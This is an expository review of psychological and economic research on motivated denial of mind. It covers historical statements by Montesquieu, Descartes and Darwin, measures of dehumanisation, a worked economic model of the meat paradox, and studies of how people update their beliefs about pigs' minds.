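# Motivated Denial of Mind: How Interest Shapes Beliefs About the Inner Lives of Animals and Out-groups

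## Mind attribution, dehumanisation and motivated reasoning

People judge which other beings have minds and how much of a mind each has, such as whether a crab feels the boiling water, whether a baby remembers, or whether a stranger grieves as they do. Psychologists call this *mind attribution*. *Mind denial* means attributing less of a mind to a being than one otherwise would, whatever the cause. The denial is *motivated* when it is caused by something the believer stands to gain rather than by the evidence. Researchers have looked for motivated denial mostly among people who eat animals, members of groups that have harmed other groups, and people who profit from the labour of others. Low estimates of the victims' minds are easy to find in these groups, but researchers dispute whether the gain produced them.

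### Three early statements

Writers suspected that interest shapes beliefs about out-groups long before anyone tested the idea. In a short chapter of *The Spirit of the Laws*, the French political philosopher Montesquieu (1748) listed the arguments he would use if he had to defend the enslavement of Africans. One is that sugar would cost too much without slaves. A few lines later he writes, "It is impossible for us to suppose these creatures to be men", because otherwise "a suspicion would follow that we ourselves are not Christians". The chapter is satire. Montesquieu had already called slavery bad in its own nature, and Goldzink, in *Negro*, an entry in a scholarly dictionary on Montesquieu, stresses that readers meet this condemnation first and so know how to take the mock defence. Goldzink counts nine arguments in it, of which the first two are economic and the next six deny Black people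 a natural equality with Europeans. The gain therefore comes before the denial, which protects the slaveholders' picture of themselves as Christians. According to WIST, a collection of quotations, American abolitionists often used the line, and Lydia Maria Child set it at the head of a chapter in 1836.

A century before Montesquieu, René Descartes had drawn the same connection but counted it in favour of his own view. Cohen (1936) translated the relevant letters in *Descartes and Henry More on the Beast-Machine*. More, a Cambridge philosopher and an admirer, wrote in December 1648 that nothing in Descartes repelled him so much as the "deadly and murderous sentiment" that animals are machines. Descartes replied in February 1649. He argued that convulsions show a body can move vigorously without the will, that craftsmen build automata that move without thought and nature may well build better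 ones, and above all that no animal has ever used real language. He conceded that nobody could prove animals lack thought, since the human mind cannot get inside them. He added only after this that his opinion was "not so much cruel to wild beasts as favourable to men", whom it absolved "of any suspicion of crime, however often they may eat or kill animals".

Descartes mentions the absolution after his arguments and as a consequence of them, so it would be too quick to read this as a confession. A view can be convenient without being held for that reason. More suspected a theological motive. On his reading, Descartes wanted to prove the human soul immortal by showing that whatever thinks must be distinct from the body, and he preferred to make dogs machines because thinking dogs would then have immortal souls too. Scholars also disagree about how much Descartes denied. Cottingham (1978),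 in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, argues that he denied animals thought but not feeling, since in the same letter he speaks of their anger, fear and hunger, and says he refuses sensation to no animal so far as it depends on a bodily organ. Cottingham admits that this is hard to reconcile with Descartes's division of the world into thinking things and extended things, which has no place for animal feelings. Newman, in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, argues that Descartes did deny animals any form of consciousness.

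The last of the three early statements comes from Darwin's private *Notebook B*, his first on the transmutation of species. He wrote that the animals "whom we have made our slaves" are beings "we do not like to consider our equals", then asked, "Do not slave holders wish to make the black man other kind". He began the notebook in July 1837 and finished it by about February 1838, while he was working out that humans and other animals might share an ancestor. A few entries later he called animals our fellows in pain, disease, death and suffering. The word *wish* makes his statement the most direct of the three about cause. However, he was explaining a refusal to admit kinship, which is broader than a refusal to admit pain, and his only evidence is the parallel between the farmer and the slaveholder.

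### Experience and agency

Saying that someone denies an animal's mind is vague unless we specify which part of the mind they deny. Philosophers and psychologists had mostly treated mind as a single scale running from none to full. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, tested that assumption with an online survey about thirteen characters: a frog, a pet dog, a chimpanzee, a foetus, an infant, a five-year-old girl, a man, a woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, a sociable robot and the respondent. Each survey covered one of eighteen mental capacities, such as feeling pain. Respondents saw the characters in all 78 possible pairs and said which of the two had more of that capacity. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

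They then looked at which capacities rose and fell together across the characters, and found two groups that accounted for 97 per cent of the variation. *Experience* is the capacity to feel, and includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and joy. *Agency* covers self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought. The split is clearest in the character of God, whom respondents rated high on agency and low on experience.

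Experience and agency are not cleanly separate, and a character who ranks high on one will often rank high on the other. The experience factor accounted for 88 per cent of the variation and the agency factor for only 8. Some capacities belong about equally to both: in the factor loadings that Gray and colleagues list in their *Supporting Online Material*, consciousness scores 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. Hunger, by contrast, belongs mainly to experience (0.97 against 0.15), and self-control mainly to agency (0.97 against 0.18).

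Other surveys in the study asked for moral judgements. When respondents said which of two characters it would be more painful for them to have to harm, their answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). When they said which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22). Gray and colleagues connect this with an old distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong. Being hurt requires the ability to feel but not the ability to plan, so an infant can be a moral patient even though hardly anyone would put one on trial.

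For anyone who wants to use a being without guilt, then, experience is the part of its mind that matters. Believing that a pig cannot suffer does far more to excuse slaughtering it than believing that it cannot plan for next week. If Cottingham is right that Descartes denied animals thought but not feeling, the letter to More absolves people of guilt for killing animals on the basis of the wrong dimension of mind.

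Each of these correlations is based on only thirteen characters, an odd assortment. The respondents were volunteers who had found the survey online, and they were mostly white, Christian and around thirty years old. The harm question measured the respondent's own distress, which is close to, but not the same as, a judgement that the harm is wrong. The correlations also don't show the direction of influence. People may spare beings because they think those beings can feel, or they may attribute feeling to beings they already want to spare.

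### Kinds of dehumanisation and how researchers measure them

Research on human groups developed separately and has its own vocabulary. *Dehumanisation* is seeing or treating people as less than fully human. *We are human, they are not* (Vaes, Leyens and colleagues, 2012) reviews its main forms, which differ in the qualities that people deny to others.

The mildest form of dehumanisation is *infrahumanisation*, in which people attribute fewer uniquely human emotions to an out-group (a group they don't belong to) than to their own group. The psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and his colleagues separated emotions that people think animals share, such as fear, anger, joy and surprise, from those that people reserve for humans, such as hope, regret and remorse. Participants see a mixed list and pick the ten or twelve words they consider most typical of a group. They tend to assign more of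 the uniquely human emotions, including unpleasant ones, to their own group, and to assign the shared emotions evenly.

The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguished two forms of dehumanisation, based on two senses of "human". *Animalistic dehumanisation* denies people the traits thought to separate humans from animals, such as refinement, rationality and moral sensibility. *Mechanistic dehumanisation* denies them the traits thought to be at the core of being human, which a machine would lack, such as warmth, emotionality and depth. Loughnan and Haslam showed the difference in 2007 with a go/no-go task, in which people react to some words and hold back on others. Participants linked artists more easily with animals and business people more easily with automata.

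| What the judge denies | What participants do | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Say which of two characters has more of a capacity | Feeling physical or emotional pain |
| Agency | Say which of two characters has more of a capacity | Making plans and working toward a goal |
| Uniquely human emotions (infrahumanisation) | Pick the words most typical of a group | Remorse |
| Traits that separate humans from animals (animalistic) | Attribute traits to a group | Refinement |
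| Traits that separate humans from machines (mechanistic) | Attribute traits to a group | Warmth |

Some researchers test whether people associate a group with animals or machines, rather than which traits they attribute to it. Goff and colleagues found in 2008 that white Americans associated Black people with apes more than with other wild animals.

Haslam uses "agency" differently from Gray and colleagues. He lists it among the things machines lack, but the agency that Gray and colleagues measured, which includes self-control, morality and thought, is much closer to his list of what animals lack. In Gray and colleagues' sense of the word, animalistic dehumanisation roughly denies people agency, and mechanistic dehumanisation denies them experience. Infrahumanisation doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because remorse and hope are feelings that need some thought. In the 2007 survey, the comparable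 items, pride and embarrassment, loaded almost equally on both dimensions.

A study may show convincingly that people think an out-group less refined or less capable of regret without showing that they think it feels less pain or fear. In the infrahumanisation studies, participants attributed as much fear to out-groups as to their own group. Rating an out-group low on refinement or regret may reduce respect and sympathy for its members without making it seem harmless to hurt them.

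The harm can still be real. Vaes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Italians received a text message, apparently sent to the wrong number, from a man who had been thrown out of his flat. The man was either Italian or German, and he expressed rage, an emotion people think animals share, or resentment, which they think only humans feel. When he expressed resentment, replies to the Italian were warmer and longer, averaging 9.58 words against 6.31 for the German. When he expressed rage, the German fared no worse than the Italian.

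Nobody in that experiment stood to gain anything from Germans. The same is true of most infrahumanisation studies, which find the bias between groups that are not in conflict and in children of six or seven. Some mind denial therefore occurs without exploitation, and a researcher attributing a denial to exploitation has to show more of it than this baseline.

### Reasoning toward a wanted conclusion

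People cannusually believe something just because it would suit them. The standard account of how wishes can still change beliefs comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review that tried to settle a long dispute. Psychologists had once assumed that people believe what they want to. In the 1970s, critics replied that people in every experiment on the subject might have drawn flattering conclusions only because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed. Kunda thought the dispute had lasted because researchers had neglected the mechanism by which wishes affect beliefs.

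She distinguished two kinds of goal. A person with an *accuracy goal* wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a *directional goal* wants a particular answer. Accuracy goals make people think harder. In a simulated murder trial by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, participants who expected to justify their verdict gave less undue weight to the evidence they saw first. This happened only if they were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict, so the goal must have acted while they were taking the information in. Trying to be accurate doesn't always help, though, and can make judgments worse if a person trusts a bad method.

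A directional goal affects what people remember and how much proof they require. Kunda argues that people who want a conclusion still try to be rational, and look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for facts and rules that support the answer they want and combine these into new arguments, without realising that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different answer. The psychologists Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg called the result an "illusion of objectivity". Kunda gives the example of a student who wants to expect academic success, recalls past successes more readily than failures, and works out a theory of why someone with that personality should do well. But Kunda adds that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and that a strong enough argument will make them accept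 an unwelcome conclusion.

A diner who would rather lobsters felt nothing cannot simply decide that they feel nothing. She needs a reason, perhaps a half-remembered remark about how simple the lobster's nervous system is. The remark may be correct, but her wish leads her to recall it and to ignore the thrashing in the pot. Motivated reasoning is unusually easy with other minds because nobody can inspect them directly, as Descartes conceded to More. It should be easiest with animals unlike us and hardest with adult humans, who can say that they are in pain.

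Kunda's distinction between wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer remains standard. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, add that someone who badly wants to be right may also want a particular answer. They leave open whether money and convenience can bias reasoning by themselves, or only where a person's sense of who they are is at stake. One argument they report is that a coffee drinker who dismisses a study on the harms of coffee is defending an identity as a coffee drinker more than the pleasure of drinking it. Similarly, a cattle farmer who believes cattle feel little may be protecting his income, or he may be protecting his idea of himself as a decent man, which is the motive Montesquieu jokes about.

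Two related theories describe the pressure behind such a wish. *Cognitive dissonance*, which the psychologist Leon Festinger set out in 1957, is the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs or values. People try to reduce it by changing what they do, changing what they believe, or adding a belief that makes the two fit, as smokers do when they convince themselves that smoking is not so dangerous. Kunda remarks that dissonance research had concentrated on when the discomfort arises and had said little about how people reduce it. Albert Bandura's theory of *moral disengagement* describes how people keep their moral standards but avoid the self-reproach that should follow when they break them. They may give the act a softer name, compare it with something worse, pass the responsibility to a superior or spread it over a group, play down the damage, blame the victim, or think of the victim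 as less than human. Denying a mind is therefore one method among many. A slaughterman can instead say that he only does what the law allows, without believing anything false about pigs.

### The claim and its two rivals

Put together, these theories give the claim that Montesquieu and Darwin hinted at a form that researchers can test. It is a causal chain:

1. A person gains from using a being in a way that harms it.
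2. The person also accepts that it is wrong to harm a being that can feel.
3. Holding to both causes discomfort.
4. The person lowers their estimate of what the being can feel, and the discomfort eases.

The lowered estimate then makes further use easier, so the process can reinforce itself. It can also stop at any step. A person who sees nothing wrong in hurting animals has no conflict and no reason to deny that animals suffer. Someone who feels the conflict may give up meat or avoid thinking about where it comes from. If this account is right, denial should mainly concern the victim's capacity for experience. It should be strongest among people who care about the victim's feelings but keep benefiting from the harm, while indifferent users may describe the victim's pain quite accurately.

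Showing that self-interest shaped a belief does not show that the belief is false. An oyster farmer may have talked himself into thinking that oysters feel nothing, and he may still be right. A taste for beef can lead people to underestimate a cow's mind, but bias can also lead them to overestimate animal minds, for example when they are fond of dogs. Descartes told Henry More that the most ingrained prejudice of all is the belief, held since childhood, that animals think, and that people hold it because animals have eyes, ears and tongues like ours.

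A survey might find that people who eat an animal attribute less feeling to it than people who do not. The chain would produce that result, but so would two quite different processes.

One explanation is selection. People may use the beings they already think mindless and leave alone those they think can suffer. If people who conclude that fish feel pain stop eating them, a survey will find that fish eaters attribute less pain to fish, even though eating fish has not distorted anyone's beliefs. Kunda addressed the same objection, that people's earlier beliefs are enough to explain conclusions that happen to suit them. Montesquieu records a case in which the order is unclear. Spaniards near Santa Marta found baskets of crabs, snails, grasshoppers and locusts, which the local people ate, and the Spaniards' contempt for such customs became a ground for enslaving them. The contempt seems to have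 come first, but the conquerors had a use for the charge as soon as they made it.

The other is information, since users and non-users often know different things. A stockman has watched thousands of cattle, while a city vegetarian may have watched only a few films about them, chosen for their horror. The stockman might rate cattle lower because he has seen how they behave, or because the routine of the yard shows him only a narrow part of what they can do. A shopper who has only bought packaged beef knows less than either. These people could disagree even if none of them had a motive for their view. Information does not explain every case of mind denial. Vaes and colleagues review work in which Cortes and colleagues asked participants how many members of various out-groups they knew and how much contact they had with them. Neither answer predicted how far participants infrahumanised the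 group. Contact is a crude measure of knowledge, though, and the participants were not using these groups.

The three explanations can all be partly true of the same person. A boy whose parents tell him that fish feel nothing is reasoning from the information he has, and he has no guilt to relieve. If he goes fishing because of what they told him, that is selection. His grandfather may have first said it to quiet his own conscience, but testing the boy would not reveal a motive. Researchers can more directly test whether a new gain changes a belief. They randomly assign who stands to gain, give everyone the same facts, and compare the ratings, as some of the experiments on food animals do.

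## What a person gains by believing that the victim does not suffer

Talking oneself out of a belief takes effort, and few people would bother for a food they hardly like or an animal they care nothing about. The pressure to deny suffering should therefore vary between people and situations. Psychologists call the conflict between caring about animals and eating them the *meat paradox*. *An economic model of the meat paradox* (Hestermann, Le Yaouanq and Treich, 2020) works out when a person in this conflict would feel better off believing that animals suffer less than the evidence suggests.

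### The eater's choice

The eater in their model buys an amount of meat *c* at a price *p*. Eating it gives her pleasure *U(c)*, and each extra portion adds a little less than the one before. It also makes her feel guilty. Her guilt is *ωxc*, where *ω* (omega) is how much she cares about animals and *x* is how much suffering she believes each unit of meat causes. What she feels overall is

*U(c) − pc − ωxc*

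Guilt discourages a person from eating meat, as a higher price would. She eats less if meat becomes more expensive, if she cares more about animals, or if she comes to believe that they suffer more. Because *x* is only her belief about their suffering, she can reduce her guilt by changing her mind, without doing anything for the animals.

Hestermann and colleagues split the eater into two selves, a device that the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole introduced in 2002. The earlier self receives news about *x*, perhaps from a slaughterhouse video. She always passes on good news. She can pass on bad news too, or she can hide it and pass on good news instead, which takes mental effort *k* to push the memory away or hunt for contrary evidence. The later self then decides how much meat to eat, knowing only what the earlier self passed on.

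The earlier self wants the later self to feel as well off as possible, and gives no weight to what happens to the animals. If she cared about the animals, she would have no reason to hide anything from the later self, because a false belief would only lead the later self to eat more meat than she should.

### A worked illustration

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of anyone's real preferences. Suppose *U(c)* = 10*c* − *c*²/2. The eater keeps buying until the pleasure from one more unit no longer exceeds its price plus the guilt it causes, so her best amount is 10 − *p* − *ωx*. Her payoff is then half the square of that amount. Let *ω* be 1 and the true *x* be 4, and suppose she believes *x* is 1 if she denies the bad news.

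| Price | Suffering she believes in | Amount she eats | Payoff she feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 (true) | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 (denied) | 7 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 4 (true) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 (denied) | 4 | 8 |

Denying that animals suffer is worth 16.5 to the meat eater when meat is cheap and 7.5 when it is expensive. If the burden of deceiving herself is 10 on the same scale, she denies the suffering at the low price and acknowledges it at the high one. She switches at a price of about 4.17, not because she has learned anything new about animals, but because more expensive meat leaves her with less pleasure to protect.

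She gains only in how she feels. If we count the true suffering against the seven units she eats in denial, her payoff is 3.5, less than the 8 she would have had by being honest.

The price rise from 2 to 5 also cuts her consumption from seven units to one. She would have cut back by only three units if her belief had stayed the same, whether true or false. The other three come from her change of mind. Hestermann and colleagues conclude that meat sales should respond more strongly to price than they would if beliefs were fixed, at least over the range of prices where people are giving up their denial.

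A stronger taste for meat raises the gain from denial just as a lower price does. If we replace the 10 in the pleasure formula with 13, the eater gains as much from denial at a price of 5 as the original eater did at a price of 2. We should therefore expect people who love meat most to deny animal suffering most. Denial then leads them to eat more, which widens the gap in consumption between them and people who like meat less.

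### Why more guilt can produce more denial

In the model, people who care more about animals are only sometimes more honest about animal suffering. A person who cares more has more guilt to escape through denial, as long as she would go on eating meat after facing the facts. At a price of 2, denial is worth about 10 to someone whose concern *ω* is 0.5, 16.5 to someone whose concern is 1, and 19.2 to someone whose concern is 1.6.

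The gain from denial peaks at a concern of 1.6 and then falls. An honest eater with that much concern would eat only 1.6 units, and from a concern of 2 upwards she would eat none and so feel no guilt. At a concern of 4, the gain is only 8. If self-deception is worthwhile only when the gain exceeds 10, a person who hardly cares (a concern of 0.4, with a gain of 8.4) and a person who cares a great deal both accept the bad news, while people in between hide at least some of it from themselves.

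Hestermann and colleagues show that, in general, a person's response to extra guilt depends on how readily she would cut down on meat. Someone who can easily eat less does so, while someone who will eat nearly the same amount whatever happens can only change what she believes. They suggest that this may explain why animal activists' shock campaigns, such as comparisons of meat with human bodies, seem to have had little success. The campaigns raise guilt, which may strengthen committed meat eaters' denial that animals suffer. This explanation is a hypothesis, since they do not measure the effects of any campaign.

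### When the later self is suspicious

So far the later self has believed whatever she is told. In the full model she knows her own habits. If she remembers good news, she allows for the chance that the news was bad and that she hid it. Let *q* be the probability that the news is bad, *σ* (sigma) the share of bad news that she accepts, and *x*H and *x*L the suffering that bad and good news imply. When she remembers good news, she believes in suffering of

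[(1 − *σ*)*q* · *x*H + (1 − *q*) · *x*L] / [(1 − *σ*)*q* + (1 − *q*)]

We use the earlier numbers and assume that good and bad news are equally likely. An eater who never hides bad news can trust a memory of good news completely, so she believes that suffering is 1. An eater who always hides bad news learns nothing from her memory and believes that suffering is 2.5, the average of 1 and 4. At a price of 2, hiding bad news is worth only about 7.1 to her, much less than the 16.5 it would be worth if her later self trusted the memory completely.

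She therefore always hides bad news if the penalty for hiding it is less than 7.1, and never does if the penalty is more than 16.5. In between, she hides it some of the time. At a penalty of 10, she hides it exactly half the time. When she remembers good news, she believes the suffering is 2, eats six units, and gets a payoff of 18 before the penalty. That is 10 more than she would get by being honest, so the gain from hiding bad news just offsets the penalty.

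This makes self-deception harder but not impossible. It also means that when the news really is good, a habitual denier does not fully believe it and overestimates the suffering. Her beliefs are correct on average across all the news she might have received, but when the news is in fact bad, everyone who denies it underestimates the suffering.

Constant denial is also pointless if the truth might be terrible enough. A person who knows that she always hides bad news from herself would later stop eating meat whatever she remembered.

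It may seem far-fetched that a diner does calculations like these about her own memory. Hestermann and colleagues respond with a second theory, from the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, in which people choose their beliefs and make worse decisions when those beliefs are false. In this theory too, eating less meat goes with more realistic beliefs. The main pattern therefore does not depend on the two selves, but it still assumes that people weigh the comfort of a belief against the worse decisions it leads to.

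### Denial in a group

People rarely eat alone, and many are distressed by harm others do as well as by their own. In an extension of the model, a group of identical people all hear the same news, and each minds the total amount of meat the others eat. After the meal, they see how much everyone else ate and may learn from it.

Suppose that the news is bad, the price is 2, and everyone else accepts the news and eats four units. If one person denies it, she eats seven, then sees how little the others ate and realises that the news must have been bad. She feels the full guilt for seven units and has also made the effort of deceiving herself. Denial leaves her worse off however little effort it takes, so everyone in this group has reason to keep accepting the news.

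Suppose that everyone else hides the bad news. They eat 5.5 units each, as they would have if the news had been good, so a person can't infer the news from what they eat. If she faced the facts, she would feel worse about both her own meal and everyone else's. Suppose also that each person minds what another eats a tenth as much as what she eats herself. Each additional eater then makes denial worth about 0.8 more to her. Constant denial is worth about 7.1 to her when she is alone, which is less than its cost of 10. With four others in denial it is worth 10.4, and all five hide the bad news every time. At a price of 5, where she would face the facts if she were alone, denial becomes stable once there are twenty others.

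Hestermann and colleagues call the two outcomes *collective realism* and *collective denial*. Both are stable in a large enough group, so two societies with the same tastes, prices and evidence could settle on opposite beliefs about animals, and a lone dissenter in a denying society is worse off for her honesty and changes very little.

Collective realism depends on the strong assumption that nobody can explain away what others do. Real people do this easily. A man whose neighbour gives up meat can decide that the neighbour is worried about his heart. The honesty of others therefore puts less pressure on a denier than it does in the model. The model also does not describe how a society might move from one state to the other.

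### How the predictions have fared

The model begins with people who care about animals, and there is reasonable evidence that many people do. Hestermann and colleagues cite an experiment by Albrecht and colleagues in which participants could pay to move a living hen from an intensive farm to an organic one. Thirty-seven per cent were willing to pay 25 euros or more, and the average amount was 14 euros.

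Hestermann and colleagues also try to explain why 63.5 per cent of California voters backed a 2008 measure against the close confinement of farm animals, although the products it would ban dominated the state's shops. They suggest that self-deception may be easier for shoppers, who can avoid thinking about cages, than for voters, who have the question in front of them. Demand for free-range eggs in California rose by 180 per cent during the ballot period, which fits this idea. But they also offer explanations that involve no false beliefs. For example, voters may want a rule that binds everyone and yet see little point in paying extra alone.

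Some direct evidence supports the prediction that heavier meat eaters deny animal suffering more. Treich, Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2018) surveyed 3,054 people in *An Economic Model of the Meat Paradox*, a seminar paper that preceded the article. Participants underestimated how much farm animals suffer, and those who ate more meat underestimated it more.

The model implies this, but selection would produce it too, because people who already held the belief would be more likely to eat meat. Even within the model the influence runs both ways, because the false belief raises consumption. The 2020 article does not use the survey, and it acknowledges that vegetarians and meat eaters might differ in belief because they know different things. For causal evidence, it relies on experiments by psychologists.

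The prediction about price would be a much better test. If selection or differences in information accounted for diners' beliefs, a change in the price of beef would give nobody a reason to think differently about cattle. If their beliefs did change, and they had learned nothing else, motivated denial would be the obvious explanation. A researcher could vary meat prices at random across canteens and then ask diners what cattle can feel. The diners would need to know that the price was unrelated to how the farmer treated the animals, or they might take expensive meat as a sign of kinder farming.

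Hestermann and colleagues do not report a test of whether high meat prices reduce denial. Treich's (2025) book chapter *An Economic Model of the Meat Paradox* extends their model to meat taxes. If the theory is right, these taxes should reduce meat consumption by changing beliefs as well as by making meat more expensive. The nearest experiment concerns meat substitutes, which should also make denial less worthwhile. In *The Impact of New Products on Ethical Beliefs*, Macdonald and Vivalt (2024) found that news of a new alternative to meat lowered moral concern about animal farming, the opposite of what their model of motivated beliefs predicted. However, participants nudged to like the alternative more did express more concern.

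### What the model leaves out

The *x* in the model covers several beliefs, including whether animals can feel pain, how farms treat them, and even whether people need meat to stay healthy. An eater can lower *x* by deciding that cows feel little, which is mind denial, or by imagining a pleasant farm, in which case she may credit the cow with a rich inner life. The model doesn't predict which she will choose, and a survey about how much farm animals suffer doesn't distinguish between them. The easiest belief to change is probably the one she knows least about, which for most shoppers may well be how farms treat animals.

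Psychologists also describe the discomfort differently from the model, in which guilt grows with every unit of meat and self-image plays no part. *Who Denies Animal Mind in Response to the Meat Paradox?* (2024) summarises an account in which reminders of suffering make a person's willingness to eat meat conflict with her idea of herself as a good person who does not harm others. If eating any meat threatens that idea, halving her consumption may do little to relieve her, and a higher price may not lead her to admit that animals suffer until she gives up meat altogether.

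The model also leaves out who supplies the news, but in practice meat companies and activists compete to supply it. Hestermann and colleagues point out that a company wanting to hide farm conditions would have willing customers, because people who would deny bad news prefer not to receive it.

They built the model for meat, but mention that it might help with other moral dilemmas, and nothing in the algebra is specific to animals. In Montesquieu's satire, sugar would be too expensive without slaves. If *c* is the amount of sugar that a European household buys, *p* its price and *x* the suffering of the enslaved people who grow it, the household faces the same choice as the meat eater. Households that like sugar more should deny more of the suffering, and a higher price should reduce denial in all households. Denial would be harder than with animals, however, since enslaved people could say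 what was being done to them.

The model fits less well for an overseer who whips his workers. A steak tastes the same to someone who is wrong about cattle, so in the model a false belief never makes meat less enjoyable or more expensive. An overseer who misjudges what his workers fear, want or plan may lose money or be killed in a revolt, and he needs to know what hurts them to rule by punishment. Because a false belief has practical drawbacks for him as well as mental ones, we should expect him to deny less than the distant customer does, or to deny only the parts of the victim's mind that he can safely misjudge.

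The model also assumes that concern for the victim, *ω*, is never negative. But some people who harm an enemy want him to suffer. If *ω* is negative, a person feels better off the more suffering he believes in, so he has nothing to gain by believing that the victim feels no pain.

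## How the wish changes the reasoning

In the economic model, hiding bad news from oneself takes effort. The model doesn't specify how people do it, but psychologists have studied this more closely. A person who would rather not believe that pigs suffer can hold unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard, give it too little weight, forget it, or avoid seeing it. She can also keep the pig out of her thoughts while she eats the pork, or accept that pigs have rich minds and ignore the implications. Researchers have found all of these habits, but some have much weaker links to self-interest than the theory suggests.

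### Demanding more proof

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in 1992 that people examine unwelcome conclusions more closely than welcome ones. In one experiment, students wet a strip of paper with saliva to test themselves for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy. Those who thought they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result and more often repeated the test.

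*Asymmetric scrutiny* is the bias of double-checking only the results one dislikes. A meat-eater who reads that pigs can use mirrors may ask, sensibly, how many pigs the scientists tested, but never ask this about a report that pigs failed to use them.

However, extra doubt can be reasonable. Someone who has always felt healthy has grounds to doubt a test that indicates illness, and someone who has good reason to think pigs have simple minds should require strong evidence before changing her view. A researcher needs to know what a person believed beforehand and how much the evidence should have changed that belief to tell bias from reasonable doubt.

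### Updating unevenly

*Changing minds about minds* (Leach, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,417 people in the United Kingdom. In the basic task, participants read short descriptions of sixteen mental capacities, such as empathy or planning. For each one, they rate from 0 to 100 how certain they are that pigs have it, which is their *prior* belief, and then see a hint that pigs do or do not have it. The researchers tell them that the hints reflect scientific research and are right two times in three. After going through all sixteen, participants rate each capacity again without seeing their earlier answers.

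Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, gives the belief she should end up with. If *C* stands for pigs having the capacity and *S* for the hint, then

P(*C* | *S*) = P(*C*) P(*S* | *C*) / [P(*C*) P(*S* | *C*) + P(not *C*) P(*S* | not *C*)]

Suppose she is 60 per cent certain that pigs feel empathy, and she gets a hint that they do. She had a two-thirds chance of seeing this hint if pigs feel empathy and a one-third chance if they don't. The top of the fraction is 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40 and the bottom is 0.40 + 0.40 × 1/3 = 0.53, so her belief should rise to 75 per cent. If the hint is that pigs lack empathy, the top is 0.60 × 1/3 = 0.20 and the bottom is 0.20 + 0.40 × 2/3 = 0.47, so her belief should fall to about 43 per cent. Each hint should double or halve the odds, so odds of 3 to 2 become 3 to 1 after a hint for empathy and 3 to 4 after a hint against it.

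A participant who moves from 60 to only 65 after the favourable hint has changed her belief in the right direction, but by ten points too little. Judging this does not require knowing what pigs can really do, because the standard is whether her belief fits the evidence she was given. In the first studies the hints were random, so no one could have learned about pigs from them.

The table shows how far people's revised beliefs were from the Bayesian answer, in standard deviations. A negative number means people revised their beliefs too little, and a positive number means they revised them too much.

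| Who judged whom | After hints for a mind | After hints against a mind |
|---|---|---|
| 401 meat-eaters, pigs | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| 400 vegetarians and vegans, pigs | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| 406 other meat-eaters, pigs | −0.21 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| 600 adults, invented animals | −0.19 | +0.34 |
| 600 adults, invented humans | −0.04 (not significant) | +0.18 |

The last two rows come from a single study, in which each of the 600 adults judged either the animals or the humans.

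In the first two samples, people changed their answers too much when a hint suggested that pigs lacked a capacity and too little when it suggested that pigs had one. Leach and colleagues tested whether this could happen because extreme first answers tend to be followed by milder ones. They simulated 10,000 sets of answers in which people ignored the hints, and none produced as large a gap. Some participants must have forgotten hints before they answered again, but forgetting alone would make people change their answers too little in both directions.

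The overshoot did not appear in the third sample, where the researchers also asked participants how accurate they thought the hints were. The shortfall after hints for a mind is therefore the more consistent of the two effects.

That third sample also tested asymmetric scrutiny more directly. Meat-eaters trusted hints that pigs have minds more than hints that pigs lacked a capacity, judging 74 per cent of the first kind accurate and 66 per cent of the second. They should have shown the opposite pattern if they were protecting a comfortable belief by doubting inconvenient evidence. Leach and colleagues then recalculated the Bayesian answer for each person using that person's own estimate of accuracy. After hints for a mind, people fell even further short of this answer (−0.36), so they changed their beliefs too little in response to evidence they had accepted as good.

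#### The same slant in people who eat no meat

If the wish to go on eating pork caused the bias, people who eat no pork should not show it. Leach and colleagues expected vegetarians and vegans to overestimate the minds of pigs. These participants started out more confident than meat-eaters that pigs have the sixteen capacities (67.8 on average against 61.6), but they updated their beliefs with nearly the same bias. The estimated difference in bias between the two groups was 0.05 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.16).

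The upper end of that interval is about half the meat-eaters' total bias of 0.30, so diet might still have a modest influence, but it can hardly be the main cause. The benefit vegetarians get from farming through milk and eggs doesn't undermine this conclusion, since 272 of the 400 ate no animal products.

The comparison between animals had the same result. Leach and colleagues gave 610 meat-eaters sixteen statements about either pigs or dogs, such as that they can remember where food is in a complicated maze. Half of the statements suggested a mind and half suggested the lack of one, and half of each kind were true. This time the hints about whether a statement was true or false really were right two times in three. At the start, participants believed more of the evidence for dogs' minds than for pigs' (63.9 against 55.9). The researchers predicted that people would overestimate dogs, which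 Britons keep as companions, and underestimate pigs. Instead, people underestimated both to about the same degree (estimated difference 0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10). Leach and colleagues registered the other four studies in advance but not this one, though its result goes against their own prediction.

Personal interest therefore explains the uneven updating poorly. It may still explain why meat-eaters start from a lower estimate, but so may selection.

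#### Is it a belief in human superiority?

The remaining study compared animals with humans. Participants read about the "trablans", an invented group said to have developed in isolation on a Pacific island. Half read that trablans were surprisingly intelligent animals, and half that they were surprisingly unintelligent humans. Initial estimates of trablan minds were almost the same (63.2 for the animals and 65.3 for the humans). When the trablans were human, people responded to hints for a mind about as much as they should and overreacted less to hints against one than they did for animals, so the bias was weaker but still present.

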